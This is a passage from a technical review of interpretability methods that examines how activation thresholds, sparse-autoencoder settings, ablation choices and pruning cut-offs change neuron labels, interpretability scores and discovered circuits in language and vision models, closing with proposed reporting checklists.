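| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The overlap is highest where the label is least informative. In a DenseNet layer that allows negative activations, default labels were most common (95%) in the middle range, which contains the values near zero. The uninformative activations therefore seem to be those closest to zero rather than the lowest.

Across the higher activation ranges in ResNet18, labels often progressed from general concepts, such as buildings or sky, to more specific objects. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific contexts. In different ranges, another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks, which have little to do with each other.

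The activation range also affects how many neurons appear to respond to unrelated concepts. Mu and Andreas had earlier judged that 31% did, based on the neurons' strongest activations. When La Rosa and colleagues considered all five ranges, the figure was about 85%. They warn that these judgements are subjective, and five labels also give more chances for a mismatch than one. But a claim that most neurons in a network respond to a single concept still needs to specify the range of activations.

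### Is the label an artefact?

A label that changes with the threshold may be an artefact of the scoring method, or the neuron may respond to different things at different strengths. In the second case, researchers should report what the neuron detects as a function of activation level.

The size effect in the horse example supports the first interpretation. La Rosa and colleagues object that size can't explain their results, because colours and objects cover similar areas on average but loosening the threshold affects them in opposite ways. This objection is weaker than it seems, because their labels can join several colours with "or", which covers a much larger area than any one colour. A better argument against the size explanation is that the strongest and weakest activations received different kinds of label even when the two ranges contained the same share of activations.

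The comparison with untrained networks suggests that each interpretation is right for part of the range. Near zero, the labels are mostly what the method would produce for random activations. Further from zero they aren't, so the variation there probably reflects something the network learned.

This variation matters for understanding the network only if the weaker activations affect its output. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the change in the network's accuracy and loss on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 1.5% of its total effect. The top 10% accounted for 31% and the top half for 77%. Strongly activating images therefore matter more than average ones, but a label based only on the top 0.2% ignores almost all of the neuron's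 effect. One neuron responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals.

Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts that predicts its activation on any image. One such description begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, where each word stands for the probability that the image shows that concept. Changing the neuron's arbitrary unit rescales the weights but leaves their ratios the same. The description needs no activation threshold, although someone still has to decide how many concepts to include.

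### What counts as "active" in a language model

Researchers define an active latent in many ways. The simplest is to count any latent with a strength above zero, which leaves the cut-off to the SAE's training. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses this definition with a JumpReLU SAE, which sets a latent's strength to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. In one layer of Gemma 3 27B, these thresholds ranged from 201 to 5,198 across latents. Active latents had a median strength of 1.67 times their threshold, and raising every threshold by 10% would have switched off only about 12% of them.

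In a BatchTopK SAE, whether a latent is active on one text depends on the other texts in the batch. To avoid this, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) switches to a fixed threshold after training. It takes the weakest activation the SAE kept in each batch and sets the threshold to the average of these values. The thresholds for six SAEs were between 0.741 and 0.787.

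*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) counts a latent as active only when its strength exceeds the median of all positive strengths in the SAE. Multiplying every strength by the same positive constant doesn't change which latents count as active, but the threshold always excludes at least half of the positive activations. If a TopK SAE has m latents and keeps k on each example, the average latent can therefore be active on at most a fraction k/(2m) of examples, whatever they contain.

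*SAE-Audit* counts a latent as present in a clinical-trial document if the SAE keeps it on at least one token, so the result depends on the document's length. A latent with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being kept on each token has an 18% chance of being counted as present in a 200-token document and a 63% chance in a 1,000-token document.

A fixed threshold can also make a change in scale look like a change in what the model represents. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) studies models that train repeatedly on their own output. It analyses a simple case in which the activation along a direction is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation s that grows with each round. The probability that its absolute value exceeds a threshold τ is

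2Φ(−τ/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a threshold of 2, this is 4.6% when s is 1 and 18.2% when s is 1.5. The direction would seem to have become four times as active, although only its spread has changed. A threshold of two standard deviations would give 4.6% both times. The study notes that this effect alone can't explain all of its experimental results.

### Labels written from the strongest examples

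Pipelines differ in which active texts they show to the language model that labels a latent. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes one pipeline that samples from every tenth of the latent's activation range and another that takes up to 16 random texts with nonzero activation. *SAE-Audit* shows the labelling model the six passages with the strongest activation and six on which the latent is inactive. It then runs a standard test of the label on the most active passages and a harder test on passages spread evenly from weak to strong activation.

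*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) shows why the harder test is needed. It studies SAEs from earlier work on Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. In the paper, a latent normally counts as firing when it reaches 60% of its maximum activation. The table compares two latents at that threshold and at 15%.

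| | Threshold: 60% of maximum | Threshold: 15% of maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent 484: share of its firing that is on glutamine | 65% | 8% |
| Latent 484: share of all glutamine on which it fires | 0.8% | about 50% |
| Latent 1242: share of its firing that is on leucine | 100% | 67% |
| Latent 1242: share of all leucine on which it fires | 2.7% | about 50% |

At the higher threshold, each latent looks like a selective but incomplete detector of one amino acid. At the lower threshold, "leucine" is still a reasonable label for latent 1242, but "glutamine" is a poor label for latent 484, because 92% of its firing is on something else. Examples from only the top of the activation range wouldn't reveal this difference.

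Researchers sometimes choose the threshold because it produces labels. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) applied SAEs to networks that classify rows of tables, and described each latent by a simple rule. One latent in census data got the rule "capital gain above 34,569", which covers 73% of the people who strongly activate it. They tried five activation thresholds and kept the one at which the most latents received a rule. This is a sensible way to build a system that explains its decisions, but it makes the share of latents with a rule look better than it would at a threshold chosen in advance. On a dataset of hand gestures, including weaker activations reduced both the number of latents with rules and the share of cases the rules covered. On a dataset of spam emails, both measures varied with no clear trend.

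A threshold can also make a score uninformative. *SAE-Audit* asked a language model to write passages matching a latent's label, then checked whether the latent's activation on them exceeded half its maximum on the example passages. As a control, it used passages written for a different latent's label. SAE latents passed on only 2% to 4% of these mismatched passages, but neurons and random directions passed on 36% to 66%, because they are active on almost any text. A high pass rate is therefore evidence for a label only if the rate on mismatched passages is low. *SAE-Audit* also compares the two sets of passages using AUROC, which needs no threshold.

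### Latents that miss what they should detect

A latent may stay inactive on some texts that fit its label, even if all the texts that activate it fit the label equally well. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated the latent and asked for ten similar ones. They left the latent's label out of the prompt so that an inaccurate label couldn't affect the result. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the latent.

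In an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents tested had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The low sensitivity doesn't seem to come from flaws in the new texts. Human judges who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

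A near-perfect score doesn't guarantee that a latent detects every case, but a sensitivity this low is unusual, occurring in 82 of 1,347 latents (6%). The rate might be different among the latents that Tian and colleagues excluded. They tested only latents that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still fired on shortened examples. These criteria excluded 79% of the sample in this SAE.

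Tian and colleagues mention absorption as one known reason a latent fails to activate on text that fits its label. For example, a latent for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because a more specific latent for algebra fires instead. The SAE's own threshold may be another cause. Tian and colleagues recorded only whether a latent was active, so in some of the failures the latent could have been just below the threshold. If so, a lower threshold would increase sensitivity but probably also produce more unrelated activations.

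Sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Among SAEs of the same size, it was higher when more latents were active on each token.

### Choosing how many latents can be active

Researchers choose the average number of active latents per token, called L0, before or during training. Unlike a threshold applied afterwards, this choice can affect which latents exist. Van der Ben and colleagues cite *Sparse but Wrong*, a 2025 paper by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, which found that an incorrect L0 makes an SAE learn incorrect features.

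Suppose a network represents French as (1, 0) and legal text as (0, 1). In the training sample, half of the texts are ordinary French, with activation (1, 0), and half are French laws, with activation (1, 1). An SAE has two latents but can use only one per text. If its directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), it can't reconstruct (1, 1). If they are (1, 0) and (1, 1), it reconstructs every text perfectly, so training favours the second pair.

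The second latent now represents a mixture of French and legal text. Its closest reconstruction of an English law, which has activation (0, 1), is (0.5, 0.5), which adds a French component that the text doesn't have. No threshold on this latent's strength would make it a latent for legal text. If the SAE could use two latents per text, the separate French and legal directions would also give a perfect reconstruction.

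Varying the activation threshold of a trained SAE can't show whether it was trained with the right L0. Researchers would need to train several SAEs with different L0 values and check whether the latent they care about appears in all of them.

### How stable are interpretability scores?

Researchers use automatic scores both to pick out individual latents and to compare types of SAE. Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether the scores are stable enough for this. They studied four of them:

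- **Simulation:** a language model uses the label to predict the latent's strength on each token. The score is the correlation with the real strengths.
- **Detection:** the model decides which texts activate the latent. The score is the AUROC.
- **Fuzzing:** the model decides whether highlighted tokens in a text are the ones that fit the label, again with AUROC as the score.
- **Purity:** the model rates how well texts fit the concept. The score is high if the texts with the strongest activations are the ones that fit.

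Van der Ben and colleagues used SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B to vary the corpus, the random draw of example texts, the language model that writes the labels, and the wording of the labels. They kept the scoring model the same.

They measured stability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

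ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

The variance within latents measures how much a single latent's score changes when researchers repeat the measurement under different conditions. If the variance is 0.03 between latents and 0.01 within them, the ICC is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. By convention, this is good, and values below 0.5 are poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when scores of the same latent differ as much as scores of different latents.

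In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
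| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a label had little effect on simulation and detection scores but made fuzzing scores unstable. Drawing new examples from the same corpus made every score unreliable. Comparing the labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because standard measures of text similarity stayed high even when scores changed a lot.

An ICC also depends on which latents are in the pool. If the variance within latents stays at 0.01 but the latents are more alike, with a variance of 0.005 between them, the ICC falls from 0.75 to 0.33. Each score is as precise as before but less useful for telling the latents apart. A score with a low ICC can't rank that particular set of latents, but it might still separate very good latents from very bad ones.

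The instability under new draws also explains why the top-ten lists for three of the four scores (simulation, detection and purity) overlapped at close to the chance rate. Two random lists of ten from a pool of 250 would share only 0.4 latents on average. The top-twenty lists also overlapped at about the chance rate or below.

### Does the choice of SAE matter less than the choice of pipeline?

Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variance in scores comes from the type of SAE, comparing BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested sets of latents, from general to specific. The four pipeline choices together accounted for more variance than the type of SAE did, for every score and both models.

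Four sources of variance combined can more easily outweigh the SAE type than one can, but a single source was often enough. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE type for less than 7%. The SAE type's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%. These percentages are approximate because the researchers didn't test every combination of choices.

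They conclude that a difference between two types of SAE, measured on one corpus with one draw, can't be reliably attributed to the SAEs. This seems too strong for random draws, because papers that compare SAEs usually average over many latents, which cancels much of the noise in individual scores. The largest difference they found between two types was 0.44 standard deviations, for simulation scores on Pythia. With between 100 and 267 latents per condition, that is roughly three to five times its standard error.

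The stronger reason for caution is that the result depends on which score is used. The same two types of SAE differed by only 0.10 standard deviations on purity and 0.01 on fuzzing. The corpus can also shift all the scores together, and averaging doesn't correct for this. Mean simulation scores on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four corpora, so two papers that used different corpora could report different averages for the same SAE.

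### When a score should depend on the text

Some dependence on the corpus is legitimate. A latent for Python syntax should score differently on computer code than on Wikipedia, and reporting both scores would describe the latent better than reporting only one. Variation due to the random draw, however, provides no information about the latent.

To test whether the corpus affects scores because latents are specialized or because the scores are noisy, van der Ben and colleagues compared two similar corpora of general web text, the Pile and C4. If specialization were the only cause, the best latents should be much the same in both corpora. But in both models, the top ten by simulation score overlapped only 0.68 times as much as chance would predict. They take this as evidence that much of the corpus effect is noise.

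That is plausible, but changing the corpus also changes the example texts, and new examples alone can reduce the overlap to chance. A better test would score each latent on several draws from each corpus, then check whether its scores differ more between corpora than within them. The ICCs in the table can't replace this test. On Apertus, the ICC for detection scores was higher across corpora (0.41) than across draws from one corpus (0.07), which would be surprising if both experiments had selected examples in the same way.

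The corpus also determines which latents researchers can score. Of the Pythia latents, 258 were active at least once in the sample from the Pile and 215 in the sample from Wikipedia. Requiring exactly ten active examples per latent halved the number of Apertus latents available. Average scores from two corpora can therefore differ partly because they cover different sets of latents.

### A conclusion that held across thresholds

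Some findings hold when the threshold changes. Jedryszek and Crook tested whether they could spend less on finding interpretable latents in their protein model by checking only the stable ones. They measured a latent's *stability* by how closely its direction matched those of its counterparts in two other SAEs trained from different random seeds.

A language model was shown five protein fragments, four that activated a latent and one that didn't belong. The latent counted as interpretable if the model picked out the odd fragment at least half the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Nine of the 17 latents with a stability of at least 0.5 passed (53%), compared with 17 of all 141 latents tested (12%).

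Jedryszek and Crook varied the stability cut-off from 0.35 to 0.70, and the number of latents tested per success stayed between 1.6 and 2.8, well below 8.3. The saving also persisted when they changed the pass mark from 50% to 40% or 60%. The conclusion that the filter saves effort therefore holds across these settings. At cut-offs below about 0.25, the filter removed too few latents to have much effect, and above 0.75 too few latents remained to judge.

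Other numbers from the same experiment were less robust. Over the same range of cut-offs, the share of interpretable latents that the filter recovered varied from 29% to 71%. The pass mark also affected how many latents counted as interpretable. Of the 141 latents, 17 passed, but 61 would have passed if they only had to do significantly better than guessing.

A sweep also tests only the choice that researchers vary. In an early version of the experiment, the language model could write only 16 tokens before answering, and it scored 17% on latents already known to detect a single amino acid, which is no better than guessing. With 512 tokens, it scored 97%. Testing these known cases exposed the problem, but sweeping the stability cut-off would not have exposed it.

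The stability filter is robust, but it isn't necessarily the best one available. Selecting latents that fire mostly on one amino acid found 14 of the 17 interpretable latents, with only 1.8 tests per success and no extra SAEs. It may have done so well because the language model relied heavily on amino-acid identity when choosing the odd one out. A stability cut-off of 0.5 would also have excluded some of the most biologically interesting latents. Four latents for zinc-binding sites and one for part of an enzyme's active site matched independent biological evidence, but their stabilities were between 0.21 and 0.41.

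## Do circuits survive a change of cut-off, metric or ablation?

Researchers find a circuit by applying cut-offs to thousands of connections and then choosing how to switch off the ones that fall below, whereas labelling a latent takes only one cut-off on one set of strengths. The usual test case is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a ball to" and should continue with "Tom".

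### How researchers find and test a circuit

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, which are blocks of neurons that process each token separately. Every component reads what all the earlier ones have written to the residual stream, so researchers can treat each pair of an earlier and a later component as a connection, or edge. If they count a head's query, key and value inputs separately, there are 32,491 edges. They usually work in four steps:

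1. Score every edge by how much the output changes when they replace the activation it carries, or estimate this from gradients.
2. Keep the edges that score above a cut-off.
3. Disable all the other edges (ablation).
4. Measure how much of the original behaviour remains (faithfulness).

The cut-off for edges has the same unit as the metric used to measure changes in the output. ACDC, a widely used discovery algorithm, removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold τ. This change is often measured as KL divergence. A researcher who uses another metric needs a new τ, and no general formula converts the old τ into the new one.

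Faithfulness on the IOI task depends on logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities:

faithfulness = 100 × (logit of "Tom" − logit of "Anna" in the circuit) / (the same difference in the full model)

If the logit difference is 4 in the full model and 3 in the circuit, the circuit recovers 75%. Adding a constant to every logit, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change this score. The score still depends on how researchers disable the edges outside the circuit. They can replace an activation with zero, with its mean over a set of prompts, or with its value on a different prompt (resampling).

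### Scores above 100% and below zero

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested how far faithfulness depends on such choices. It compared the methods of seven earlier papers on circuits and found no two the same. It then retested the best-known IOI circuit. The originally reported score was 87%, measured after replacing the heads outside the circuit with their mean activations on sentences containing three different names.

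| Change to the original method | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- |
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

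Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. A score above 100% means the circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one by a wider margin than the full model does.

The last row of the table changes only the order of averaging and dividing, not the network. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Scores also varied greatly between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

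The gap between edges and whole components can be large in other models too. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested sets of edges from five language models by keeping either only the selected edges or every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. Keeping the additional edges raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, rather than concluding that one ablation is correct. They support this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information but resampling leaves it intact, so the edge is essential only under zero ablation. Three discovery algorithms that use or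 approximate resampling had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but the reference circuit assumed zero ablation. When the reference circuit was based on resampling and all three algorithms scored edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

For the IOI task, zero ablation therefore suits researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation suits those who only want to know how the model chooses between the names.

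Zero ablation can also fail the test of invariance. In GPT-2, a head can add the same constant to its output for every text, and so can the attention layer as a whole. The zero point of a head's output is arbitrary, because the model adds the two constants together and moving part of one into the other doesn't change any prediction. But setting the head's output to zero deletes the head's constant, so the damage differs between two equivalent versions of the model. Mean and resample ablation avoid this because their replacement values include the constant.

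The choice of ablation can affect whether a group of neurons seems to hold relevant information. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the model Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random ones had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions also had almost no effect, because those values hardly vary. The model relies on these neurons being active, but there's no sign that they carry information about a particular city.

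### Pruning an attribution graph

Attribution graphs are a newer kind of circuit whose nodes are latents instead of heads. Each edge's weight estimates one node's direct effect on another. Researchers prune these graphs by share of influence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, keeps the fewest nodes that account for 80% of the total influence and the fewest edges that account for 98%.

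If a graph is pruned to the nodes that make up 80% of the total influence, doubling every influence doesn't change which nodes are kept. But the number kept depends on how evenly the influence is spread. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image-generating model, the same cut-off kept a median of 310 nodes for image-latent targets and 493 for text-latent targets, even though the text graphs were smaller before pruning. A larger pruned graph may therefore mean only that influence is spread more evenly.

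*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) measured how much a circuit changes with the cut-offs. For each of 50 prompts in Gemma 2 2B and 20 in Llama 3.2 1B, Parekh pruned the same graph nine times, each with a different combination of node and edge cut-offs. On average, two circuits from the same graph shared only 33% of their combined edges in Gemma and 35% in Llama.

Parekh also compared three settings, and each stricter setting kept a subset of the edges that the looser one kept. Of the edges that survived any setting, 2.5% survived all three, which means only that the strictest circuit was 2.5% of the size of the loosest.

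Parekh proposes reporting the edges that survive every setting. To test whether these edges matter, Parekh replaced the activations of the nodes they connect with those from a prompt that has a different answer. This moved the output 57% as far towards the other answer as replacing every node that survived any setting, while replacing random nodes moved it 20% as far. The edges do seem to be important, but partly because they are the strongest. Edges that survived all 25 settings had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived only one, so requiring edges to survive every setting works much like raising the cut-off.

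### Many circuits can pass the same test

Even if researchers agreed on every choice and accepted only circuits with a perfect score, they could still end up with different circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network, and an average of 536 ways to interpret each one as a series of logic gates.

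As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpreted circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit still didn't give a unique answer.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subgraphs of a language model that both reach perfect accuracy on the IOI task, although only 4.1% of their combined edges appear in both. This result adds to the evidence from toy networks because a language model might have fewer redundant components.

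Yavuz found something similar among neurons, in an experiment prompted by an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire had removed 18 neurons from a large model, which then answered "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. To find out how many neurons such a change needs, Yavuz gave three smaller models questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the film's main character, and selected 12 neurons for each question. Giving these neurons their activations from the first step alone (who is the main character?) usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, in this case Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12.

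The whole group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, four to eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

Whether a group looks unique also depends on how close the model was to changing its answer. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the data. No longer counting an exact tie as a change of answer also reduced the number of cases in one model from four to three.

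Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) rightly argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that ablating a circuit supports a claim about the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, but not the claim that the behaviour is located there and nowhere else. They recommend stating which explanations fit the evidence equally well. A claim about the mechanism should hold for all of them, much as the test of meaningfulness requires a claim to hold under every admissible change of unit. But algebra determines which changes of unit are admissible, while the tests researchers have run determine which circuits remain possible explanations.

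Méloux and colleagues note that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a model may be content with any circuit that works. Uniqueness matters more when someone presents a circuit as the reason for a model's behaviour.

### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

Psychologists use *multiverse analysis* to measure how far a result depends on the analyst's choices. They run every combination of the options they consider defensible instead of picking one. Three choices with two options each give eight analyses, or specifications. A *specification curve* shows the results in order and marks which options produced each one. The method assumes that someone can identify the defensible options, and critics dispute how well this works.

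Mahale (2026) applied it to the IOI task in GPT-2 small in *Explanation Multiplicity*. Mahale was responding to the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of how those systems work. Circuits could be a source of such descriptions. Mahale argues that a description is worth filing only if a second competent analyst would produce a compatible one.

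Mahale fixed the plan in advance and varied seven choices, taking every option from published software. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed on every run, leaving 15,840 specifications, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its main layers (early, middle or late) and size (sparse, moderate or distributed).

The *flip rate* is the chance that two specifications picked at random lead to different statements. If N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that lead to statement c,

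flip rate = 1 − (the sum of n_c(n_c − 1) over all statements) / (N(N − 1))

If five of ten analysts report early layers, three late layers and two middle layers, the flip rate is 1 − (20 + 6 + 2)/90, or 69%.

In Mahale's data it was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the specifications, was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it depends on a sparse circuit in late layers. In the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the combined edges appeared in both.

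Agreeing on a single choice in advance would not have helped much.

| Choice that all analysts share | Options | Remaining flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 6 | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Source of the replacement activations | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random draw of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

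Mahale also proposes a rule for accepting such evidence. If π* is the share of specifications that lead to the commonest statement, a regulator who tolerates a disagreement of α should accept the statement only if

π* ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 20%, the most common statement would need an 80% share, about twice what it had. Even the vaguest description Mahale tried, which had only two possible versions, reached only 73%.

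### How much of the disagreement is about size?

The contradiction between early and late layers comes largely from comparing very large circuits with small ones, since the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges received the same statement. It must have been "early layers, distributed", because no other statement about distributed circuits was common enough to cover them all. That was the most common statement overall, and these circuits account for 87% of its cases. A circuit with 10,000 edges contains 31% of the edges in the model, so we probably learn little about how GPT-2 chooses a name by calling it "early".

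Differences in circuit size also lower the overlap. If one circuit has 25 times as many edges as another, they can share at most 4% of their combined edges. Mahale's counts imply that 47% of pairs differ in size by at least this much. So the median overlap of 4% is weak evidence that the methods pick out different parts of the network.

Mahale knew that size distorts the pooled figures, and also compared only circuits with the same number of edges. Among these, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed when the statement mentioned only the layers, and 27.5% disagreed when size was left in the statement. Mahale breaks down the second figure by size. Circuits with 5,000 edges or more never disagreed, while about 45% of same-size pairs with 2,000 edges or fewer did, so the 27% average understates disagreement among circuits small enough to work as an explanation.

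The high discard rate makes all these percentages less certain. The threshold rule found no acceptable circuit in 52% of the specifications. It kept 99.7% of those that used the comprehensiveness metric but only 22% of those that used sufficiency, so over half the surviving circuits come from comprehensiveness, one of four metrics. Since the metric is also the most influential choice, a different threshold rule could have raised or lowered the flip rate.

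The result could also depend on how Mahale designed the program that writes the statements. Moving the boundaries between size classes gave flip rates between 70% and 77%, so those boundaries aren't responsible for the result. But every version of the program describes only a circuit's location and size. Mahale didn't test statements about what the components do, such as "some heads copy the name that appears only once", which might be more stable.

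The discovered circuits also reflect something about the network. Among sets of edges of equal size, discovered circuits led to different statements in 27.5% of pairs and random sets in 42.3%. The random sets' overall flip rate was lower than the discovered circuits', at 67.7%, but only because large random sets touch every component and so always lead to the same statement. These results come from one small model and one task, and Mahale has planned a replication on a second model, Pythia-160m.

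### Different circuits, same computation?

One possible defence of circuit discovery is that a network contains many versions of the same mechanism, and each analysis happens to find one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues present the best evidence for this. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and must produce D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

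The circuits looked specialized. Those from different bands shared 37% to 76% of their combined edges, depending on the model, and those from the same band shared slightly more. To test whether this mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the other conditions. Across the five models, the other conditions gained 81% to 97% as much as the band itself. Moving τ up or down one step changed circuit size two- or threefold, but changed these percentages by at most 5.5 points.

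To check that their method doesn't always find such transfer, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt and using a memorized table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for each rule. In these models, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect a real difference in mechanism.

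Whether the bands are specialized at all may depend on the ablation. With resampling, the edges helped their own band by an extra 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The researchers attribute this advantage to the resampling because it vanished under zero ablation. But zero ablation left the three largest models barely able to do the task, so there was little to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, about 5 to 7 points, but not statistically significant. A small real effect remains possible.

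Mahale challenges this defence by measuring whether the IOI circuits succeed and fail on the same sentences, as they should if they were versions of one mechanism. Two circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, which is barely better than chance. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

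That conclusion is too strong, for two reasons. First, a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest were right about 51% of the time. If the task is only to choose between two names, that is no better than guessing, and circuits that can't do the task have no mechanism to agree about. Second, the most accurate circuits were right 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of sentences. Their kappa was low only because their rare mistakes fell on different sentences.

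The same point weakens one argument on the other side. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. But the circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy, and at those levels two circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples. The transfer between bands is much better evidence that the circuits do the same job.

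The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the algorithm, metric and cut-off the same for each model, and in the four larger models every circuit retained at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale changed the method and accepted many circuits that performed far worse. Quite possibly, good circuits for one task are interchangeable but defensible methods often fail to find them.

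Even if circuits are interchangeable, a statement about location still depends on which circuit the analyst found. If a network can do the same job through early or late layers, a document that attributes the job to the early layers describes only one of the possible circuits. A statement about the job itself could hold for both. To test this, someone could rerun Mahale's grid, keep only the circuits that perform well, and check whether the edges found by one method help the circuits found by another. They would first have to decide how well a circuit must perform to be kept.

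## What should a paper report so that readers can separate the finding from the choices?

Mahale ran 15,840 analyses of one behaviour, but most papers report only one or a few. Their readers need enough detail to work out which parts of a finding would hold with a different unit, threshold or method. In 2026, several groups proposed rules for reporting this detail.

### Published proposals

The most concrete rules cover automatic scores for latent labels. The Minimum Reporting Checklist of van der Ben and colleagues has five fields:

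- **Corpus:** its name, size and subject area.
- **Sampling:** how many activating examples the researchers used, and how they selected them.
- **Draws:** the number of independent random draws. Authors who made only one should acknowledge this as a limitation.
- **Explainer:** the name and version of the model that writes the labels.
- **Stability:** at least one measure of how much the scores or rankings change between runs.

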